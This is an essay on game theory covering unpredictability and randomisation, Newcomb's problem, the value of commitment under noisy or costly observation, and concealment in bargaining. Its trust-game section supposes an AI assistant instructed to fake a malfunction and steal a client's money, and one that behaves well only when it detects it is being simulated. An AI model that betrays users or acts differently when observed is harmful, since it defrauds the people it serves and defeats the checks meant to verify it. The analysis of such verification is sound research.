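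One could also accept that the buyer is inconsistent over time but deny that this is a fault. In some problems, a causal decision theorist would pay before the prediction to bind himself to an act that he would reject afterwards. He can explain the change by saying that he lost control over the prediction once it was made. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such control between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

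Other defenders might amend the theory. They could have the buyer choose a plan for both days at once, which would save him the 20 cents, but he would still lose money if he faced the Tuesday offer alone. Or they could have him consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the worst of them. He would then buy neither box, since each is probably empty under one of the distributions. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat this as a serious possibility. They also note that a buyer who follows *evidential decision theory*, which judges an act by what the agent should expect on learning that he has chosen it, would value either box at 75 cents and buy neither.

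The buyer loses money both because the seller can predict him and because he doesn't account for this. He can avoid the loss by becoming harder to predict or by taking the prediction into account. In matching pennies, where he has to play, he can only become harder to predict.

### A coin that costs a million dollars

In *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent may take a closed box, or both that box and an open one that contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is not trying to beat anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares put the predictor's accuracy at 99 percent.

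A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the million is already either in the closed box or not, and taking both gets him an extra $1,000 in either case. He usually finds the closed box empty, while an agent who takes only that box usually gets the million. His defenders say that he made the best of a poor set of options, since the predictor had already left the closed box empty when he chose.

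Nozick added a proviso to stop agents from confusing the predictor by tossing a coin. If the predictor expects the agent to randomise, it leaves the closed box empty. The table gives the average payoffs, assuming that a predictor who cannot foresee the toss fills the box half the time and that, under the proviso, the predictor detects everyone who tosses.

| What the agent does | Average payoff |
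|---|---|
| Takes the closed box only | $990,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $11,000 |
| Tosses a coin, no proviso | $500,500 |
| Tosses a coin, with Nozick's proviso | $500 |

Tossing the coin costs an agent who would otherwise take one box $489,500 without the proviso and $989,500 with it. Without the proviso, an agent who would otherwise take both boxes gains $489,500 by tossing. So even when tossing isn't penalized, whether an agent should do it depends on what the predictor would otherwise have predicted.

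The proviso works because others can predict an agent's decision to toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that this decision should be as easy to predict as any other, even when the result of the toss is not. This doesn't matter to a tennis server, because his opponent cannot use the knowledge that he randomises. A predictor that hands out rewards, however, can withhold them from anyone who tries to hide their choice by randomising.

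### Ways of becoming unpredictable

In a contest where being unpredictable helps, an agent can use an outside source of randomness. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, notes that a person who chooses at random among *n* options cuts a predictor's chance of success to 1 in *n*. Dice are random enough for most purposes. If the predictor could calculate how the dice will fall, the person could use a quantum process, which on the usual view of physics nobody can predict even in principle.

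Scriven thought that people could do better than choose at random. He imagined a *contrapredictive* person, whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. If she knows what information the predictor has and can work out what it implies, she can find out what he predicts and do something else. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must imply either a false prediction or none. In matching pennies, Odd would win every round this way, instead of breaking even as he does with a coin.

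The predictor can't solve this by expecting her to do the opposite and reversing his prediction, because she can work out the reversed prediction and defy that too. Scriven accepted that a person with *n* options can prove at most *n* − 1 predictors wrong at once, since each wrong prediction uses up an option. With two options, she must choose which predictor to prove wrong.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson identify a gap in the proof. Both people need time to calculate, because he has to reproduce her reasoning to predict her, and she has to reproduce his to defy him. Each person's reasoning includes the attempt to reproduce the other's, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven's argument works only if both can have enough time at once, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to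 believe this is possible.

If he finishes calculating and she doesn't, she never learns the prediction, so she can't defy it and he is right. If she can keep calculating longer than he can, he can't finish his prediction and must guess. So for any given predictor there could be someone he can't predict, and for any given person there could be a predictor who can predict her. Neither claim implies Scriven's much stronger one, that there could be a person whom no predictor can predict. Letting her calculate for as long as she needs wouldn't support his claim either, because the predictor could be allowed to do the same, and then neither might ever stop.

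Defying the prediction is a risky defence. It works better than flipping a coin if the agent can out-calculate the predictor, but it fails if the predictor can out-calculate the agent, whereas a coin flip works equally well in either case.

An agent can also keep its payoffs secret, by saying nothing about them or by seeming irrational. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a theorem about players who do this. They begin with a version of matching pennies played for treats. B buys A an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. A and B play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes any of the treats.

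Suppose first that A and B care only about today's prize. If A is fairly confident that B will play tails, A's best response is to play tails for certain. If B is a good predictor, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising. But a strictly rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him, given his prediction. In Foster and Young's example, B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. She would randomise only if her tastes for cones, chips, cokes and shakes balanced at exactly that figure. The history of play allows only a finite number of predictions on any given day, and the chance that her tastes balance at one of them is zero. The same is true of A, so neither player randomises, and at least one of them is predicting badly.

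The theorem extends this to players who care about the future. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, and each player's payoffs are changed by small random amounts that only he knows. The players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from past moves. With probability one, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method he uses, and his forecasts remain badly wrong a positive fraction of the time.

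Secret tastes can thus partly replace a coin flip as a way for a player to be unpredictable. He can't rely on them, because the theorem doesn't show which of the two players will fail to predict the other. It also doesn't apply to a predictor who can read the player's code or learns his payoffs some other way. Foster and Young add that an outside observer may find stable averages in the players' moves even while the players predict each other badly.

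### How well people randomise

People are poor at producing random sequences in their heads. In laboratory experiments, which the psychologist W. A. Wagenaar reviewed in 1972, they usually switch between options too often. A real coin produces runs of the same result that look suspicious to most people, so they avoid such runs in their own sequences.

People also switch too often when they play for money. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times for a nickel a round. In equilibrium, each player plays the joker with probability 0.4 and each of three number cards with probability 0.2, independently of earlier rounds. Walker and Wooders retested the results and could reject the hypothesis that each choice was independent of the last for 15 of the 50 players. Chance would produce two or three rejections, and 13 of these 15 players had switched too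 often.

Walker and Wooders tested whether experts do better by recording 3,026 first serves from ten major men's tennis matches. They divided the serves into 40 groups according to who was serving and from which side of the court. If both players are in equilibrium, serves to the left and to the right should win equally often, since otherwise the server should aim more often in the better direction. They could reject equal win rates in only one of the 40 groups, and chance alone would produce about two rejections. In O'Neill's experiment, they could reject equal win rates for ten of the 50 players.

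The servers still switched too often. In Walker and Wooders's data, servers changed direction 1,409 times, while a random ordering of the same serves would give about 1,345 changes. The excess is statistically significant but small, raising the chance that the next serve goes the other way by about two percentage points. Given the winning chances in the table at the start of this section, a receiver who knew of a shift that size and exploited it fully could win at most six extra points in a thousand. Some of the switching could be deliberate, if a serve to a new spot is harder to return.

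In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) repeated the study with ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches. Men's win rates again fitted the theory very closely. Women's fitted less well, because of matches in which the receiver was among the lower-ranked players. Neither men nor women served completely at random, but men came closer, especially the higher-ranked men. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men and women differ because the serve matters more in men's tennis, so a predictable server has more to lose.

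The best results come from football. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks involving 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers. Only two kickers had scoring rates that differed significantly between the two sides, and there was no sign that a player's choice depended on his earlier ones. Each player had taken part in at least 30 penalties over five years, so weeks might pass between one and the next. It may be easier to ignore a choice you made a month ago than one you made half a minute ago. Gauriot and his colleagues also point out that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, but the analysis treats these as the same contest.

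It is doubtful that athletes carry the skill elsewhere. In *Experientia Docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional players and college students play abstract games in a laboratory. They reported that the professionals' choices were close to equilibrium and independent of each other, while the students' were not. Gauriot and colleagues report that Levitt, List and Reiley failed to replicate this in 2010, and that Wooders argued the same year that the original data don't fit equilibrium either.

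Experts can also go on making such mistakes in their own sport. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched between choices too often. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimate that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year and a football team more than half a game. Using a list of random numbers would fix the excess switching, but the coach would still have to work out how often to call for a fastball.

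## What a commitment is worth when others see it imperfectly or at a price

A tennis server who randomizes serves with the right odds can announce those odds before the match and lose nothing. In games that are not zero-sum, a player can often gain by announcing a choice, if he cannot go back on it. A *commitment* is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices. The *leader* is the player who commits first, and the *follower* is the player who responds.

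Heinrich von Stackelberg worked out the leader's advantage in 1934 for two firms that sell the same product. If one firm commits to a large output, the other does best to produce less, and the first earns more than if both had decided at the same time. In 1960 Thomas Schelling extended the idea to military and social conflicts. He pointed out that a commitment works only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it.

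The economist Kyle Bagwell reduced Stackelberg's market to two outputs for each firm. C is what a firm produces if both decide at once. S is what it produces in Stackelberg's version, which is more than C for the leader and less than C for the follower. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. He gets 6 rather than 5 if she chooses S, and 4 rather than 3 if she chooses C. The follower knows this and chooses C too, so each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees his choice, she answers S with S and C with C. He therefore chooses S and gets 5, so the commitment is worth 1 to him.

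He can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If he chooses S slightly more than half the time, the follower's best response is always S, and he averages almost 5.5. This works only if she knows his odds but doesn't see the result of his draw. If she saw the result, she would answer C with C, and he would average only 4.5.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that in generic games (those without coincidental ties between payoffs), a leader who commits to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both sides decide at once. Roughly, this is because he can commit to the probabilities he would have used in that equilibrium, and he may find better ones.

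The follower gets 2 when she can see the leader's choice and 4 when she can't. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) explains that she is worse off because the leader knows she is watching. If she could watch without his knowing, he would choose C and she would still get 4. Kovařík and colleagues give a similar example in which a player's payoff can fall from 2 to 1 once she can simulate the other player, even though simulating is free and optional.

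### When the follower may be misinformed

In *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995), the follower receives a report of the leader's choice, and the report has a small chance of being wrong, for example one in a hundred.

If both players are certain that the leader will choose S, the follower will treat any report of C as a mistake and choose S anyway. The leader can foresee that she will do this even when the report is accurate, as it almost certainly will be. He can therefore switch to C and get 6 instead of 5, so the players cannot both rationally remain certain that he will choose S.

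Now suppose both players expect him to choose C. The follower dismisses any report of S and chooses C. He would get 3 from S but gets 4 from C, so he chooses C. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and its outcome is the same as if she had received no report.

The argument holds however rarely the reports are wrong. Even if only one in a million is wrong, the leader's payoff in a pure equilibrium is 4, compared with 5 if the reports are perfect. A perfect report of C proves to the follower that he chose C. When errors are possible, she is already sure of his strategy in equilibrium, so she treats any report that conflicts with it as an error.

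Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on considering only pure strategies. They show that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to Stackelberg's when errors are rare. In this equilibrium, the leader occasionally chooses C, so the follower has a reason to take reports seriously.

Let ε be the chance that a report is wrong. The follower prefers whichever of S and C she thinks the leader more likely chose. If he chooses S with probability 1 − ε (99 games out of a hundred when ε is 1 percent), false reports of C are as common as true ones, so a report of C leaves her indifferent between S and C. She can then answer a report of C with S with some probability *x*, and always answer a report of S with S.

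The leader must also be undecided between S and C, since otherwise he would not mix. Suppose the follower chooses S with probability *a* when he chooses S, and with probability *b* when he chooses C. He expects 3 + 2*a* from S and 4 + 2*b* from C, and these are equal when *a* − *b* = 1/2. Since *a* − *b* = (1 − 2ε)(1 − *x*), she must set

*x* = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

and his average payoff is then

5 − ε/(1 − 2ε)

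| Wrong reports | Leader chooses S | Follower answers a report of C with S | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes the equilibria at each level of accuracy and finds that this equilibrium exists only if at least three-quarters of reports are correct. If errors are more common, the follower can't make the choice matter enough to the leader, whose payoff drops from 4.5 to 4.

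One weakness of the reply is that the leader has no positive reason to keep to these odds, since S and C are worth the same to him. The game also has a second mixed equilibrium, in which he chooses S only with probability ε and averages barely more than 4. Under Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection, players settle on the equilibrium that favours the leader. But players who share a different expectation could settle on either of the others, and no player would gain by changing alone.

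### What people do with a doubtful report

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, who could earn up to 6.40 German marks a round. The payoffs followed the same pattern as Bagwell's and produced the same mixed equilibria. Each leader wrote his choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside and wrote down her own choice before opening the envelope.

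Forty students played with perfect information, forty with 1 percent errors and forty with 10 percent errors. Each played five rounds, never with the same partner twice. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10 percent errors.

| Wrong reports | Leaders choosing S in the first round | In the last round | Over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
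| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

With 10 percent errors, most leaders began by giving up the advantage, much as Bagwell's argument predicts, but learned to use it within a few rounds. Leaders whose choices were always seen correctly used it less than leaders who faced 1 percent errors. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, since several leaders in the error-free group switched to C for no apparent reason after the game had become obvious.

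The followers' behaviour explains what the leaders learned. In Bagwell's equilibrium, a follower ignores a report of S and chooses C, but followers in the games with errors did this in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly believed the report and chose the best response to it. If followers respond this way and 10 percent of reports are wrong, a leader earns 4.48 marks on average by choosing S and 3.52 by choosing C.

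Huck and Müller cannot rule out that experienced players had reached van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The leaders' choices fit it well, but the followers' fit less well. In the sessions with 10 percent errors, followers answered a report of C with C about seven times in eight, when the equilibrium calls for about five in eight. It seems more likely that they simply believed the reports. Even if every leader had chosen S, a follower who did so would have lost only 1.60 marks in one round out of ten, so she had little reason to learn Bagwell's logic.

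A commitment can thus keep its value despite a small chance of error, because the observers are less sophisticated than the theory assumes. A leader can't count on this if his followers are experts or lose heavily by acting on a false report.

### When looking costs something

In another version, which Felix Várdy analysed in 2004, the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, but only if she pays a small fee. Morgan and Várdy (2005) explain in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* that Bagwell's argument carries over. If the leader is certain to choose S, the follower learns nothing by looking, so she doesn't pay. But if she isn't going to look, he should choose C. However small the fee, the only pure equilibrium is again for both to choose C.

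The leader can again restore the value of his commitment by occasionally breaking it. In Bagwell's game, suppose the fee for looking is *k* and the follower chooses S when she doesn't look. Looking helps her only if the leader has chosen C, when it raises her payoff from 3 to 4. If he chooses C with probability *k*, her expected gain from looking is therefore *k*, which equals the fee.

She must look often enough to discourage him from choosing C more often than that. He gets 5 from S whether or not she looks. From C he gets 4 if she looks and 6 if she doesn't, so he is indifferent if she looks half the time. With a fee of 0.1, he keeps his commitment 90 percent of the time, she checks it 50 percent of the time, and he averages the full 5. In this game's mixed equilibrium, the fee doesn't lower the leader's average payoff as long as it is no more than one half. Above that, looking is never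 worth the fee to her, however uncertain she is about his choice.

In some games, the leader can't restore the commitment this way. Morgan and Várdy consider two pressure groups that spend money to win a favourable law. The more a group has already spent, the less an extra dollar adds to its chances, so it always has exactly one best amount to spend. The leader is therefore never indifferent between two amounts and can't credibly randomise. Because the follower can work out what the leader has spent, it won't pay to check, and moving first has no value however low the cost of checking.

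Sport can be different because results depend on luck as well as effort. Even if a long jumper knows exactly how hard the previous jumper tried, she doesn't know how far he jumped, so it is worth a small fee to see the result. Morgan and Várdy prove that commitment then keeps its full value if the fee is small enough, because chance gives the follower something to learn.

The result for pressure groups also depends on how the follower can observe the leader's move. If she can choose how precise a signal to buy, as in Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024), there is a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

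*The Fragility of Commitment* extends the negative result to many standard models of competing firms, in which any small cost of observing the leader's move removes the leader's advantage. The advantage returns if the players are boundedly rational, as in *quantal response equilibrium*, where players tend to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think that real followers nearly always have a reason to look. The negative results require the follower to be certain what the leader has done before she looks. In practice she may be unsure whether he is rational, what he wants or what he believes, and any such doubt makes looking worth something to her. This is a good reason not to expect tiny observation costs to undo real commitments. But it doesn't show that every commitment will hold, because looking may cost more than a slight doubt makes it worth.

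Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also analyze a market in which the follower sees the leader's choice with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. If the leader commits to a large output, he gets 7 if the follower cuts back and 4 if she doesn't. If he keeps to the ordinary output, he gets 10 if she cuts back and 6 if she doesn't.

Suppose she expects the large output, and so cuts back whenever she sees nothing. He gets 7 by producing the large output. If he produces the ordinary output instead, he gets 6 when she sees it and 10 when she doesn't, which averages 10 − 4*p*. So he keeps the commitment as long as *p* is at least 3/4, and no randomising is necessary. If *p* is 2/3 or less, there is an equilibrium in which he gives up on leading. If *p* is between 2/3 and 3/4, there is no pure equilibrium.

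A follower who misses one choice in a hundred therefore damages a pure commitment much less than one who is misinformed about one in a hundred. When the first follower does see the leader break his commitment, she has no reason to doubt what she saw. Gueth, Muller and Spiegel tested this design experimentally in *Noisy leadership* (2006) and found that leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choices, though the gain was smaller than the theory predicts.

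### Paying to simulate a partner

In Bagwell's game, the leader gains by committing but the follower loses. In a trust game, both sides can gain if one can show the other what it will do. Kovařík and colleagues ask whether the other side will pay to find out.

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers an AI assistant that could make $50,000 with the money, to be split equally. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and take everything. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

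| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without further information, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. Bobble therefore shares some of the assistant's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do. If she pays, she trusts the assistant when the simulation shows it will cooperate and walks out otherwise.

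Bobble can't simply cooperate all the time. If Alice were sure of that, she would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would gain by betraying her. There is, however, an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble betrays her. Her expected payoffs are:

- Trust blindly: 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*
- Simulate: 25(1 − *d*) − 7

Blind trust and simulation differ only in what she stands to lose. Blind trust loses her 100 with probability *d*, while simulation always lowers her payoff by 7. The two are equal when 100*d* = 7, so Bobble betrays her 7 percent of the time. Either way, her expected payoff is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25.

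Let *t* be the probability that Alice trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By betraying her, Bobble gets 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two options give Bobble the same average payoff when 150*t* = 25, so Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates five times in six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000 compared with what they would get if Alice walked out.

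Alice falls $8,750 short of the $25,000 she would get from a partner certain to cooperate. On average, about $5,830 of this goes to the programmer and about $1,170 is lost to theft. The other $1,750 is the profit she misses when Bobble has planned a betrayal, whether or not she catches it.

Lowering the price of simulation makes Bobble betray Alice less often but doesn't change how often she simulates. If simulation costs *c* thousand dollars, Bobble betrays her *c* percent of the time, and her expected payoff is 25 − 1.25*c*. How often she simulates depends on what Bobble could gain by betraying her, which the price doesn't affect. At prices above $20,000, she would do better to walk out, and the equilibrium disappears.

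As in Várdy's version of Bagwell's game, an agent that wants others to check it must leave them just enough doubt to make checking worth the price. Like the leader in that game, Bobble bears none of the cost in equilibrium. It averages $25,000 at any price up to the limit, so it has no reason to make simulation cheaper as long as Alice plays this equilibrium.

But she may not be, because there are also equilibria in which Bobble plans to betray her at least 72 percent of the time and she walks out without simulating. She expects simulation to turn up good news too rarely to be worth $7,000. Bobble could remove these equilibria by paying Alice more than $7,000 to simulate. She would then always simulate, and Bobble would always cooperate. In a 2024 follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice would be tempted to do a cursory analysis and keep some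 of the subsidy.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the good result extends beyond Alice and Bobble. They define a *generalised trust game* as one in which both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium if the player who can be simulated could openly commit to a pure strategy. Except in games with certain ties, every such game has an equilibrium with simulation that leaves both players strictly better off than any equilibrium without it, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

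In zero-sum games, by contrast, only the simulator can gain, whatever simulation costs. In games between these two cases, the effect depends on more than whether the players trust each other. In *chicken*, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver is paid to simulate the other, she always does so, which lets the other commit to driving straight, and she loses the equilibrium she would have preferred. Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which both players benefit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive.

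The results assume that Alice simulates the same assistant that will later manage her money, but Bobble could give her fake code or change the code afterwards. They also assume that the assistant can't tell a simulation from the real thing. If it could, it could cooperate only in simulations, where nothing is at stake. Each of these possibilities makes a favourable simulation weaker evidence, so Alice should be willing to pay less for a simulation.

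### A robot with its own coin

In the trust game with Bobble, Alice's simulation reveals what the assistant will do, including the result of any random draw. The 2024 follow-up asks what happens if she can learn only the probabilities. Bob now sends a robot to deal with Alice, and she can pay $2,000 to simulate it. Again in thousands of dollars:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
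| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice could foresee the robot's action, the calculation would be the same as before. Bob would betray her 2 percent of the time, she would simulate four times in five, and their expected payoffs would be 17.6 for Alice and 20 for Bob.

Now suppose she can learn only the probability *x* that the robot will cooperate. A robot that always cooperates earns Bob 20. If he replaces it with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, Alice will see this when she simulates, but she will still trust it, because a 1 percent risk of betrayal isn't worth walking out over. Bob can go on lowering *x* until trusting the robot is worth nothing to her:

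20*x* − 100(1 − *x*) = 0, so *x* = 100/120, or about 83.3 percent

At this point Bob expects 33.3 if Alice trusts the robot, instead of 20. He has no reason to stop at 85 percent, where her profit from trusting the robot would just cover the $2,000 she spent on simulating it, because she can't get that money back by walking out. Bob knows that she will therefore trust any robot that cooperates at least 83.3 percent of the time.

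Alice can predict that if she simulates, she will find a robot barely worth trusting and end up $2,000 worse off, so she doesn't simulate. If she trusted blindly, Bob would send a robot that always betrays her, so she walks out and both get nothing. Kovařík and colleagues show that this is the only equilibrium outcome whenever simulation costs anything, however little.

The collapse shows a limit to von Stengel and Zamir's result. A leader does very well by committing to a mixed strategy if the follower can see it for free. But in this game, the best mixed commitment leaves the follower no profit, so if she has to pay anything to see it, she will not look, and the leader gains nothing from committing.

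More generally, Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, learning only the probabilities cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The proof assumes that he never chooses a response when another would be better for both of them. Such a player can respond as harshly as possible to every move except the one he wants her to make, and reduce her profit from that move until she has no reason to pay for a simulation.

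### Trusting a little

The outcome changes if Alice can partially trust the robot. For example, she could register her business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. Both sides would make less money if the robot cooperated, but the robot could steal less if it betrayed her. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted it partially or fully.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
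|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot betrays** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Bob is again tempted to lower the robot's rate of cooperation, but he now has to stop sooner. If he goes too low, Alice will switch from full trust to partial trust, and he will earn much less. She is indifferent between the two when

20*x* − 100(1 − *x*) = 10*x* − 25(1 − *x*)

This gives 85*x* = 75, so *x* = 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. If the robot cooperates at this rate, Alice expects 5.88 from full trust, which is enough to cover the cost of a simulation.

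Bob must still give her a reason to simulate instead of trusting the robot partially without looking. In equilibrium, he therefore sometimes sends a robot that always betrays her. If he does so with probability δ, she gets:

- Simulate, then trust fully or walk out: 5.88(1 − δ) − 2
- Trust partially without looking: 5.88(1 − δ) − 25δ

These are equal when 25δ = 2, so Bob sends the treacherous robot 8 percent of the time and Alice expects 3.4.

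Bob must also be indifferent between his two robots. The 88.2 percent robot earns him 29.4 if Alice simulates it and trusts it fully, and 11.8 if she trusts it partially without simulating it. The treacherous robot earns him nothing if she simulates it and 25 if she doesn't. He is indifferent if she trusts partially without simulating 69 percent of the time and simulates 31 percent of the time, which gives him an expected payoff of 17.2. Alice and Bob are both better off than if she had walked out, although Bob does much better than Alice.

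Partial trust helps only if it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. Under full trust she can gain 20 and lose 100, and under partial trust she can gain 10 and lose 25. If partial trust halved both figures, to 10 and 50, it would be the same for her as tossing a coin to decide whether to trust fully. Bob could then go down to 83.3 percent as before, and she would have no profit to pay for a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of the positive result for games with several levels of trust, provided the simulated player gains enough from full trust.

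Simulation that reveals only probabilities can also help when two players must agree on one of several ventures before the question of trust arises. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues construct, Bob usually sends a robot for the venture Alice likes best but occasionally sends one for the venture he likes best. This gives Alice a reason to find out which robot he sent.

In the original game with Bob's robot, where Alice can only trust or walk out, the robot's private coin costs Bob $20,000. Alice would deal with him if she could foresee the robot's draws, but she can't, so she walks out. Being able to use a hidden coin hurts Bob whatever he intends. He could avoid the loss by building a robot that plainly has no source of randomness, or by giving Alice the random numbers it will use. Odd, in matching pennies, would pay to have such a coin, but Bob should be willing to pay up to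 $20,000 to get rid of his, although he might want to keep it for other purposes, such as choosing a password.

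## Commitments that need something kept hidden

There is a strong case that some bargains and commitments work only while part of the agent stays hidden, even though Alice's trouble with Bob's robot, like the example of Stackelberg's firms, suggests that an agent with good intentions should let others see as much as possible. A seller gets no more than his lowest acceptable price if the buyer knows that price and can commit to a final offer. An employer can bully a worker into voting a certain way if the worker can show him the ballot.

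### The bet and the person who took it

Hiding a commitment usually defeats its purpose, but hiding related facts can help. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives an example of both. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying it for $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off, so he will refuse. A seller who knows about the bet does better to take $16,000 than to lose the sale.

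If the buyer keeps the bet secret, the seller will go on asking for $19,000 and expect him to give in. He can't, so the sale falls through, and he loses a house he would gladly have bought even at that price.

But the buyer does have a reason to hide who took the bet. The seller could offer that person $100 to cancel it, and he would accept because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The seller could then hold out for $19,000. Schelling suggests betting with somebody the seller can't easily reach, or with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much.

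### Concealing one's limit

The seller also has a limit, which is the lowest price he would accept. Suppose the buyer knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $12,000 to $20,000, and that he can commit himself to a final offer. In thousands of dollars, an offer of *P* succeeds with probability (*P* − 12)/8 and gains him 20 − *P*, so on average he gains

(20 − *P*)(*P* − 12)/8

This is greatest when *P* is 16. If he knew the seller's limit, he would offer exactly that.

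| | Limit hidden | Limit known |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average gain | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Seller's average gain | $1,000 | $0 |
| Chance of a sale | 50% | 100% |

The seller gains $1,000 on average by hiding his limit, and the buyer loses $2,000. The difference is the value of the sales that fall through because the buyer's final offer is too low.

A seller who can't go below $17,000 would like to prove this before the buyer commits to $16,000. Schelling points out that the truth is easier to prove than a falsehood. For example, a seller can show audited accounts or, more convincingly, a tax return, since there are penalties for falsifying one. But if sellers with high limits can prove them, a seller who offers no proof reveals that his limit is probably low. Concealing a limit therefore works best when no seller can prove his.

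Two sides can sometimes find a deal without showing each other their limits. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a mediator who receives an offer from each side and announces only whether the two are compatible. If they aren't, neither side learns the other's figure. A buyer could not convincingly promise to forget the seller's figure after hearing it, but he can leave the comparison to a mediator who won't reveal it. Government statisticians similarly get people to report their incomes by publicly guaranteeing not to pass the answers to the tax office.

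### Concealing a way out

An agent that threatens an action that would hurt both sides would like to be able to back down if the threat fails. But Schelling notes that a visible escape route makes the threat less credible. The agent can either give up the escape route, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it, or hide the route.

Union leaders sometimes stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that they could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to. Suppose some of them also have a private understanding with their members that lets them call off a strike. Giving in would cost the firm 2, and a strike would cost it 5, so the firm gives in if it thinks the union is at least 40 percent likely to be really bound. Up to 60 percent of unions could keep a secret way out, and firms would still give in to all of them.

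Each union is safer with a secret way out than without one, so more than 60 percent may end up having one. Firms will then refuse the unions' demands, and the unions that really are bound will have to strike. Firms believe the unions that have a way out only because other unions don't have one. If firms could see which unions had a way out, only the unions without one would benefit.

Once a threat has failed, both sides want a way out of it. Schelling suggests that the threatened side can help by interpreting the original demand in a way that lets the threatener back down without appearing to. This is easier if the demand was vague. But vagueness also weakens the threat beforehand, because the threatened side can foresee that both sides will later agree on a convenient interpretation.

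Secrecy can also keep people from committing themselves. A negotiator who announces his demands in public stakes his reputation on getting them. If both negotiators do this, they may end up with positions that neither can abandon. Schelling observes that two sides who fear such a deadlock may agree to keep their talks secret so that they stay free to compromise.

### Staying out of reach

A threat achieves nothing if the person being threatened can't receive it. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo, the Duke's deputy, plans to execute a prisoner, whose sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo wants to sleep with her, and when she refuses, he threatens to have her brother tortured. Schelling remarks that she would have been better off if she had never made her identity known, because the threat of torture was useless to Angelo until he had somebody to threaten.

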